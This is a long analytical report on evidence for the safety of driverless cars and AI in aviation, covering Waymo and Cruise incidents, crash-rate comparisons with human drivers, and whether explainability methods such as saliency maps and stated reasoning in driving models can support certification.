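Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so when some cars had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, the software calculated that they were in its way and they drove on. Waymo's account, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The company's own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, its engineers found the cause in October, and every car had new software by 17 November. The formal recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles.

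A novelty detector would probably not have prevented these violations, because the software had recognised the bus and was already yielding to it. The fault came from a new prediction method interacting with an old feature.

Austin's school district has the best records because all 519 of its buses have cameras. On 20 November it told Waymo that five violations had occurred since the company's letter of 5 November announcing a fix. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, but that does not explain the later cases. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test. Two or three more violations followed, according to an official cited in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The total reached 24 by mid-January, up from the 19 cited in late November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025),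 an email from NHTSA to Waymo.

In one of the January cases, on the morning of the 12th, an empty Waymo car facing a stopped school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as preliminary, and its publisher, the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has not yet determined the probable cause. It is not known what the worker could see or how long they had to look. Five human drivers also passed the bus, but the case shows that asking a person is not automatically a safe fallback.

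On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. The problem therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months. If that release caused ten violations a month and the repaired version caused six a month over the next four months, most violations would have come after the update even though it cut the rate by 40%. NHTSA has withheld the total count, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

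Nobody outside Waymo and the investigating agencies knows why the later violations happened. They may have the same cause as the earlier ones, or they may result from mistakes by remote workers or something else. The Austin official said that some cars did not stop at all before reaching the bus, which doesn't fit the fault described in the recall. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the fault was old, Waymo missed it or left it unfixed, and if it was new, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

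The two sides also disagree about how bad the cars were. Waymo believed that the November update had made them better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that their record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Either could be right for a particular period, since the answer depends on how many stopped buses the cars met.

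### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car continued at reduced speed and was swept into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down but not stop for such water on roads with higher speed limits.

The car had evidently recognised that something was wrong, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) leaves the field for the cause blank, so it is unclear whether the car chose the wrong response. The software may have estimated the depth badly, given the danger a low probability, or had no instruction to stop on a fast road, where stopping is also dangerous. Each of these faults would need a different repair.

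On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when those roads might flood, and it began work on a permanent fix. These first measures in effect made the operational design domain smaller, without changing how the cars respond to water. This approach is quick and sensible, but it depends on someone predicting the flood.

A month later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. One Waymo car had to be recovered and "a handful" of others were held up for a time, the company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Waymo said the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued an advisory, but that these alerts were only one of its inputs. One passenger told the newspaper that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety at a church with a flooded car park.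 Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about water from other sources, such as a burst main. Weather controls would not help with that kind of flooding, so the car itself would have to recognise the danger and stop.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Some Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of junctions, where drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

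The cars did recognise the condition. They are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the software sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and that some of the delays added to the congestion. The company suspended the service and directed its cars to park.

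If remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 30 arrive each minute, 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. Each request may be reasonable for the individual car. The system fails because a city-wide event leads hundreds of cars to request help at once, when the company may have hired only enough people for ordinary days.

Waymo said it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes some of the caution the checks provided. The company has not said how many requests arrived or how long the cars waited, so outsiders can't tell whether the change is large enough.

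### Roadworks that cars did not recognise

The clearest example of a failure to recognise something comes from Waymo cars in Phoenix. In April 2026, they drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into planned roadworks, once on the 11th and five times on the 19th. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars did not recognise the signs. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones that closed a lane. The software may have failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to the recall report as quoted by The Washington Times (2026).

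It does not say which reason applies to which car, or whether the cameras missed the Phoenix signs or the software misread them. The failures were clustered, with five cars failing on one day in one city and seven on another day in another city, because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

### Cruise's collision in 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had the most serious of these failures. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

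Engineers at Exponent, a consultancy working for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had registered the collision but classified it as a side impact, to which its normal response was to pull over. One camera had the woman's legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not classify or track them, so it had no record of a person under the car.

The car therefore failed to perceive the most important fact and treated an extraordinary collision as routine. Its fallback, pulling over, then did further harm. Designers chose it because it is usually safer than stopping in traffic, but after this collision the only safe action was to stay still. Exponent's findings explain the sequence unusually well, but they cannot show how often the same software would have misclassified other collisions.

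California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and the company recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. Cruise never returned to driverless passenger service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024, so the repair was never tested on the road without a human driver.

### What evidence would settle the point

In most of these cases the system detected the unusual condition, or at least part of it, and the failure came later. That supports the sceptics' doubts about fallbacks more than their doubts about detection. But these cases became public because something went wrong. Nobody reports it when a car detects a flood and turns back, so it is impossible to say how often detection works.

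The missing figures for the school buses probably exist. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025) asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each of its cars had encountered, which software version was running in each incident, and what part remote workers played. It also asked for video showing what the software predicted and planned. With those answers, an investigator could calculate a violation rate for each version and distinguish cars that never recognised the bus from cars that recognised it and drove on. Showing with 95% confidence that a repaired version passes fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000 would take about 30,000 encounters without a violation.

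Detectors need a different test. Outside assessors could choose conditions the developers have not seen and measure how many the system recognises, from how far away, what it does next, and how many false alarms it raises in ordinary driving. A good result would prove little about other kinds of condition, so different assessors would have to repeat the test with new conditions.

The most convincing evidence would come from hazards that nobody selected for a test. If companies froze a detector's settings, disclosed them to the regulator, and then reported every real surprise over several years, the record would show whether one general method catches new hazards as they appear. If each hazard needs its own repair after the first failure, as school buses, floods and roadworks have so far, then the faults are being found through monitoring rather than by the cars themselves.

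## How much an operating record can show

Discovering some faults in service is easier to accept if a company's cars are already safer than the drivers they replace. The second disagreement is over whether a driving record can establish that they are safer when nobody can explain the network's design. There is also disagreement about how safe is safe enough.

Waymo has published the most detailed record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

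| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag fired in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's cars with a count of crashes would make the cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

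They then weight the human crash rate in each part of a city by Waymo's mileage there. Suppose people have 5 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and Waymo drives 80% of its miles downtown. The benchmark is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 injury crashes per million miles. Finally, they raise the human injury rate by about 47% to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without this correction, Waymo's overall injury rate would still be about 74% below the benchmark. They make no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

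The percentages in the table imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, against an expected 58. To allow for chance, Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval. It runs from 0.6, the average at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance, to 8.8, the average at which three or fewer would. The true reduction is therefore probably between 85 and 99%. Waymo uses a related binomial method for percentage differences, which gives almost the same answer when there is this much human data. Neither interval accounts for errors in the benchmark, such as a wrong correction for unreported crashes.

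### The published studies

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven up to the end of January 2025. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and compared the rate of each with the local human rate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower (confidence interval 87 to 99%), and its rate of airbag crashes there was 91% lower (76 to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and single vehicles were also significantly less frequent, and no crash type was significantly more frequent.

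The later figures have the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169. A carefully driven car can avoid running a red light more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind.

Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluation because so much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo also chooses the measures. In June 2025 it stopped displaying its comparison of police-reported crashes because, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), California's police records miss many crashes that only damage property. The reason is plausible, and the figures remained available to download. But at 7.1 million miles, that measure had shown a smaller reduction than the one for injuries, 55% compared with 80%.

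In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, released an independent study as a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The three researchers read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, with an interval of 60 to 75%.

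The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where there were just two crashes. The missing California records may explain part of the San Francisco result, since they make human drivers look safer.

San Francisco also shows how much a benchmark can depend on the area it covers. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most.

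Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than that of human drivers even under the less favourable choice. Across all cities, Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 55% lower, although it includes minor complaints that a human driver might never have reported. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but only a very large error would reverse its direction.

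### What the miles say about deaths

Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in the areas Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or once per 45 million miles. This rate is higher than the national death rate per mile partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At this rate, human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about six times over 271.3 million miles.

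Reports identify two fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo before July 2026. The first was a multi-car wreck in San Francisco in early 2025, which NBC Bay Area described as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. The second was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. A Waymo had slowed to 8 mph to let a pedestrian cross a driveway, according to the federal report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. A motorcyclist hit the back of it and was thrown into the path of another car. Waymo counts three crashes with serious or fatal injuries in total, so at most one other crash could have been fatal, unless a police report is still missing.

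A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, outside the period and the five areas covered by Waymo's comparison. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault.

Waymo's two fatal crashes, against the six expected at the human rate, are encouraging, but chance could explain the difference. At the human rate, two or fewer would occur about 6% of the time, and the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. It drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 17 million a month. If fatal crashes continue at the same rate, the difference would become statistically significant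 at around 410 million miles, early in 2027.

Waymo also offers indirect evidence. Its researchers reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with Waymo's software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good test of whether the cars avoid human mistakes such as speeding, but it cannot reveal mistakes that people do not make, because the reconstructed crashes involve only human mistakes.

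### Objections to the comparison

Many Waymo cars are empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated the effect using federal reports from all operators. Among crashes with an injury, a tow or a deployed airbag, the share that caused an injury was 66% for human-driven cars and 28% for driverless cars. It was 44% for driverless cars with someone aboard, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

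This weakens the claim about injuries but doesn't refute it. If every Waymo crash had carried the same injury risk as a crash in an occupied car, Waymo's injury rate would rise by a little over half, to about 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below its benchmark. Waymo points out that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries.

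Another objection is that the average driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog SF (2026) calls "safer than humans" unpleasant, though better than nothing. Teoh and colleagues note that the human rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A careful driver would have to be 5.6 times safer than the benchmark to match Waymo's injury rate. Some careful drivers may be that safe, but the available data cannot show it.

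A third criticism is less persuasive. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. But in the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, people drove more than 4,000 miles for every mile driven by Waymo. Although Waymo's share has grown since, and is larger in San Francisco itself, such a small fleet can be much safer than human drivers without visibly changing a city's totals.

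To match police records, Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touches its vehicle, so it leaves out crashes that a Waymo helps cause without contact. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not approved to use, and it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. The comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway, and would exclude it on any road because nothing touched the Waymo.

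For the same article, a journalist read the reports of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or fired an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo may have contributed to a few of the crashes, mostly by stopping in the wrong place or for too long. Jang found a similar pattern across operators. In rear-end crashes above the severity threshold, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, while human drivers did both equally often. Some of that imbalance could come from driverless cars braking too readily, which makes them more likely to be hit.

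### Whether the record carries over

The record measures a whole service, including its remote staff and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. One remote worker's wrong answer preceded a school bus violation in Austin, but remote staff can also help after a crash. The NTSB reports that when a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice, but the company does not publish how crash rates depend on that help. A company that copied the neural network but employed fewer remote workers could not claim the same record.

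Waymo can also keep its cars off roads that may flood, while the human benchmark includes people who drove through storms. This probably explains little of the difference in crash rates, since only 5% of the human crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on wet roads. A restriction like this matters more when the company wants to remove it, because the record includes no driving without it.

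New cities offer some evidence. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its comparison in June, and by the end of that month its injury rate there was 87% below the benchmark. It had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so this is weak evidence. Atlanta also gets little snow, like the earlier cities. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that Waymo was driving in Denver by August. Waymo also had a different vehicle model, the Zeekr RT, on the road in Las Vegas. The published comparison covers neither city. It also excludes freeways, where 22% of human police-reported crashes in the IIHS study areas took place.

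Results are harder to separate by software version. Waymo's totals combine every version since 2020, although more than half of the miles were driven after September 2025. If one release doubled the injury rate for two months, over 35 million miles, it would cause about 23 extra injury crashes, but Waymo's overall advantage would fall only from 82% to 80%.

Waymo could examine each version separately, and at its present size it would quickly notice a release that was much worse. A release that caused injury crashes at the rate human drivers do would cause about 15 in a week, instead of the usual two or three. A moderate decline in safety is much harder to detect. A release 50% worse than the last would cause about 17 injury crashes in a month instead of 11, but a release that was no worse would also cause 17 or more by chance in one month out of 14. No version will drive enough miles to measure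 its death rate before the next one replaces it. Waymo relies on its safety case to approve each release, and uses the crash record to check afterwards that the process works.

### Operators with thinner records

One company's good safety record is weak evidence that another company's system is safe. In 2024, when Waymo and Cruise were both small, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* compared their driverless crash rates in San Francisco. It put Waymo's rate below the human benchmark and Cruise's well above it, although both companies used learned components and had permission to operate.

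Waymo is the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, but that it redacts nearly all the important details, including the account of what happened. Having no reported injuries would mean almost nothing over a few hundred thousand miles but would be impressive over 20 million, and the public cannot tell which figure is closer to Tesla's mileage.

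Over the same months, Amazon's Zoox reported five injury crashes and May Mobility reported two. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the car could not steer because the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel. Apollo Go, a Chinese service, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. In early April, its cars stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have resulted.

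### A human driver or one failure in a billion hours

Car regulators mostly compare a system with a human driver, which is a far looser standard than aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, human drivers in the IIHS study areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 1.8 million hours, roughly 550 times as often as aviation's limit allows.

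At 25 miles an hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. If a flight controller had flown for that long without a catastrophe, an assessor could be 95% confident only that catastrophes occur less than once in 3.6 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could lose an aircraft every 14 months and still be consistent with that record. Confirming aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours with the same confidence would take three billion hours without one. Waymo would have to drive 75 billion miles to accumulate that many hours, which would take more than 350 years at its present pace.

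The human standard is easier to test because people crash often, with nearly four injury crashes per million miles. A fleet can therefore show within weeks that its rate is lower. The same record can't show that the fleet meets the aviation standard, because the failures that matter for that standard are too rare to appear in it.

The human benchmark also differs from the aviation standard because it averages over all causes, so a car can make up for a new kind of mistake by avoiding many old ones. Aviation regulators judge each catastrophic failure separately, so a flight controller that prevented a hundred pilot errors would still fail certification if one unusual image could make it crash the aircraft. Ruling out such a crash requires knowledge of the design, or a backup that works when the controller is wrong.

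### Data that would settle the disagreement

For cars, most of the missing data would be easy to collect. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its mileage by month and location, and to separate driverless from supervised driving. They also want federal reports to use the injury scale that police use, and to distinguish remote control of a car from remote advice. Adding the software version, road type, weather and number of requests for help would let researchers test how much the record depends on each.

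More miles in the same cities would eventually answer the question about deaths, but they would not show whether the record predicts performance somewhere new, which sceptics doubt. An operator could test this by publishing an expected injury rate before it enters a snowy city, opens its freeway service to more riders or changes its sensors, and then reporting the actual rate, whatever it is. If such forecasts held in several unfamiliar settings, regulators would have good reason to rely on past driving when approving the next one. If crash rates instead jumped each time and fell only after repairs, the record would be evidence mainly about the places where Waymo has already driven.

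## Whether explaining a network's decisions helps to certify it

A good record in one city would be better evidence of how self-driving cars will perform in the next if regulators knew why the cars drove as they did. The third disagreement is over whether regulators need to know this. Some researchers want people to be able to follow a network's reasoning before it controls anything dangerous. Others think regulators should judge a network only by what it does. The argument is often confused because people who ask for an explanation may want different things.

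### Who needs an explanation, and when

Engineers and certifiers want to understand a network before they approve it. Pilots and other operators want reasons they can use while the system is running. Investigators want to find out why a system acted as it did before an accident. EASA covers all three in its 2024 guidance and defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how a system produces its results.

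| Who needs it | What the maker should provide | AI levels |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and certifiers, before approval | Methods that link inputs to outputs, expose remaining bias and look for unintended behaviour | All |
| Operators, during use | Clear, relevant and valid reasons at the right time | 1B to 3A |
| Investigators, after an accident | Recordings of what the system received, what it did and how it interacted with the crew | All |

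EASA subdivides its levels of authority by letter. A level 1A system helps a pilot notice things, for example by highlighting nearby aircraft, and existing rules on cockpit design already cover that. A level 1B system might recommend a diversion airport, and the pilot needs to know the reason to judge the advice. Operators still need explanations up to level 3A, where a person can override a system that normally acts alone, but level 3B has no operator to inform.

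The entries for level 3 are provisional because EASA did not add guidance for that level until its June 2026 draft. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft still separates explanations for operators from explanations for specialists. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the formal rules proposed in 2025 also cover explainability.

The amount of explanation engineers need depends mainly on how much harm a failure could do. EASA concedes that a well-documented training process may not reveal enough about the inner design of a complex network.

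Whether an explanation helps operators depends on the situation. A novice with time to spare may want a detailed account, while an experienced pilot under pressure needs a few words. In the most urgent cases, EASA sees no benefit in explaining anything until afterwards. An aircraft touching down at 67 metres per second travels 200 metres in the three seconds it takes to read a sentence. In such cases, pilots have to rely on what they learned in training about how the system usually behaves.

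Investigators need a recorder that starts automatically, survives a crash and keeps its data without power. The recording should show what the system did, but it may not show why. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a workshop presentation, lists the difficulty of inferring causes from observable behaviour as one obstacle to understanding AI incidents.

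### What the main methods produce

Attribution maps colour each pixel of an image according to its importance to the network's output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. Another method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness. Suppose a simple steering model multiplies each of three pixels by a weight and adds the results, so that each pixel's gradient is its weight.

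| | Centreline | Asphalt, left | Asphalt, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, trained model | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Gradient × brightness, trained model | 1.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient × brightness, random weights | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The second method marks the centreline as by far the most important pixel for both the trained model and a model with random weights, because the centreline is the only bright pixel. Its map of the trained model therefore offers little reassurance. The gradient shows that the trained model is most sensitive to the asphalt on the right. Both maps are correct, but the second method shows what contributed to this output, while the gradient shows what could change it.

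A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers fit to the network's outputs. In the two-neuron steering network used earlier to illustrate formal verification, the steering angle in degrees equals the aircraft's distance in metres within 1 metre of the centreline, so the rule y = x fits perfectly there. At 2 metres the rule predicts 2 degrees, but the network still gives 1. Engineers can read a surrogate, but they can rely on it only where they have compared it with the network.

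Developers can instead build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum in which every input has a visible weight. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies this idea to photographs with a network designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes to the answer.

Researchers also search the numbers inside an ordinary network for patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as a runway edge. They may collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly, or train a small classifier to detect a property from the network's internal state. If the classifier can detect a shadow, the internal state contains information about it, but that information may not affect the steering. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the pattern and see whether the output changes. The specification from ISO/IEC (2025) also counts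 experiments of this general kind as explanation methods, including ablation, in which engineers remove part of a system and measure the effect.

### Whether the maps depend on the network

A saliency map that highlights the centreline will satisfy an engineer who expects the network to follow the centreline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the learned weights of trained image-recognition networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and redrew the map at each stage. In another, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels for the training images and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

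Plain gradient maps and maps from a method called GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Two other methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image and needs no training. An engineer using them to debug a network would have learned almost nothing about it.

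Methods that multiply by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, although the positive and negative values were scrambled. People judging the maps by eye would have missed this change, but a similarity score that took account of the signs fell to zero almost immediately. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as passing fully.

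Passing this check is not strong evidence either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as the bare minimum, because a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites later work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the result depends on the data, so engineers cannot compare methods by this check alone. The patch-based network from 2025 passes, since its maps changed greatly when its designers randomised its weights.

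These limits matter for certification because EASA lists attribution maps and local surrogates among the methods that makers might use. It also asks makers to ensure that explanations for operators are valid, but doesn't propose a way to show that they are.

### Driving models that state their reasons

Some recent driving models write a short explanation before they plan a path, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is entering a crossing. These explanations would be useful to operators and investigators if the plans depended on them.

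Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on about 50,000 recorded scenes, with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, but leaving out the car's own speed, recent path and route made them much worse. A model with neither camera images nor reasoning did as well as one that had everything, or better, by using the car's existing motion as a shortcut. GPT-4.1 had also written the reasoning in the training data after seeing the path the human driver took, so it was an explanation after the fact.

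*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text inside finished models to test whether each one uses its own reasoning, which comparing separately trained models cannot show. One of them, ORION, looked the most trustworthy at first because its stated intentions matched its actions most closely. But the inserted text affected ORION's plan regardless of what the text meant. When the researchers inserted text from an occasion when ORION had braked, the planned path became shorter at 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order shortened it at 81.4% of steps, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it at 90.4%, by nearly twice the distance.

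Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of text. On an empty simulated road, text about a car that was not there shortened its planned two-second path by 0.39 metres on average, while text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the researchers kept inserting text about the imaginary car, the vehicle was 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. The earlier version, Alpamayo R1, responded only a third to a fifth as strongly. The newer model had extra training to align its words with its actions, but it also had more data and a stronger base model, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues regard these effect sizes as upper limits, because the simulator's images differed from the model's training images and may have made it rely more on text.

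Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found a weak connection in all four models they tested, including ORION and both versions of Alpamayo. They changed the decision stated in each model's text, measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase:

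effect of meaning = change after altering the meaning − change after a paraphrase.

If the altered text moves the path by 50 centimetres and the paraphrase moves it by 40, the change in meaning accounts for only 10. The measured effects were small compared with the effect of blanking the cameras.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict over Alpamayo 1.5. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so an effect can be small by comparison and still matter on the road. The text may also have more influence on an empty simulated street, where there is little to see. An assessor would therefore have to test the connection in the conditions the maker wants approved.

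A model that acts on its stated reasons can go wrong when those reasons are false. On an empty suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its explanations described nonexistent obstacles such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced the explanations with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. The explanations would have helped an engineer find the fault, but they did not prevent it.

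Further training may make the reasoning more useful. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that drafts a manoeuvre, generates text about whether it is safe, and revises the manoeuvre. This improved the accuracy of its paths by up to 17.6% and its safety measures by 20.5%. These averages suggest that the text influences the model's decisions, but not that every stated reason is the real one.

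### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models instead of opaque models with explanations attached. An explanation that always agreed with the network could replace it. If it agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users do not know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. She finds that simple models often predict just as well when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests.

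The tests of maps and stated reasons support her first point. The second is harder to apply to camera images, because a single pixel has no meaning that a rule could use. Rudin's group has built networks that classify a photograph by comparing its parts with stored examples that a person can inspect, but the best-known demonstration involved recognising bird species. Her argument is more practical for systems such as the collision-avoidance networks discussed earlier, which take five meaningful numbers as input.

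Designers can also make part of a system readable. Researchers could trace the errors in Boeing's taxiing system to its network because the steering controller was separate and handwritten. They could not have done that with a single network that turned pixels directly into steering commands.

Models with readable rules still fail in new conditions. For example, a driving rule to follow the white line is useless when snow covers the line. But an inspector who reads that rule can predict the failure and ask for a remedy, which nobody can do by reading a network's weights.

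### The comparison with licensing people

The opposing argument is that authorities license pilots and drivers without examining how their brains reach decisions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Wired in 2018 that people cannot explain most of what they do either, and that regulators should judge networks by their performance. His claim about people has some support in psychology, where Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that people often give confident but mistaken reasons for their own choices.

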